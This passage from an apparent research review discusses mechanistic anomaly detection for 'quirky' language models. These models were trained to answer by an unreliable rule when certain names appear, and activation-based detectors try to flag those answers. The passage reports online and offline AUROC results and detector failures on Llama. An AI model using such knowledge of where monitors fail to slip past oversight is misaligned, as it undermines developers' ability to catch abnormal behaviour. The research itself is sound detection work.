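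None of their experiments covers a weight λ in the training loss. λ is also a single number, but it affects every parameter of a network that trains on outliers, so the network may learn to recognise the dataset those outliers come from, as the CIFAR-10 sweep by Bitterwolf and colleagues suggests. The post-hoc α lost little of its tuned gain on unseen outliers, but that is no reason to expect the same of λ.

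### Anomaly detectors for language models

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found a similar dependence on test data in language models. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, they used a model's internal activations to detect when it answers questions abnormally. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentions one group of names, such as Alice, and to use an unreliable rule when it mentions another group, such as Bob. A detector should flag the second kind of answer without having seen labelled examples of it.

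The trusted data for fitting the detector contain only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test contains hard questions with other names from both groups. A good detector must therefore accept hard questions the model answers normally, even though they differ from the trusted data, and flag only those the model answers by the unreliable rule.

Johnston and colleagues compared an online setting, in which developers fit the detector to trusted data alone, with an offline setting, in which they also have the test data but no labels showing which answers are abnormal. The most successful offline method rescales the test activations by the spread of the trusted ones. It then combines the distance from the trusted average with the distance along the direction in which the test activations vary most. If abnormal answers cause much of this variation, that direction helps find them.

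In an earlier report by EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, the best average AUROC on the small open model Mistral 7B was 87% online and 94% offline. On some tasks, detectors exceeded 99.9% with test-set statistics and 95% without them. On others, they reached high accuracy only with settings that may be difficult to tune, or did not reach it at all.

Nearly all of the average improvement came from three difficult tasks: science questions, judging a text's sentiment, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On the other seven, the best online method already had an AUROC of at least 98.8%, so the offline method could gain at most 1.2 points on each. Those seven tasks therefore account for less than one point of the 6.5-point difference in the averages. The remaining gain averages about 19 points per difficult task.

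The offline detectors did not get labelled outliers, so their advantage is milder than that of Lee and Kang's same-dataset fitting. The test statistics also include the hard questions that the model answers normally, so some of the gain may come from adjusting to those. Another EleutherAI post, *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, also found that methods did better when they evaluated whole batches of test data instead of one input at a time, but a system that must stop the first abnormal answer has no such batch.

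The results also depended on the model. With the same offline method, average AUROC was 93.6% for Mistral 7B but 79.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, another small open model. On tasks other than arithmetic, online detectors for Llama averaged below 80%, and many were close to guessing. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks.

EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* links Llama's poor results to a smaller distance between the average activations for the two groups of names. This distance explained detection performance well, much as the length ‖Δ‖ limits what a linear detector can achieve. On the tasks where detection failed, Llama had learned the abnormal behaviour somewhat less strongly than Mistral, but still showed it.
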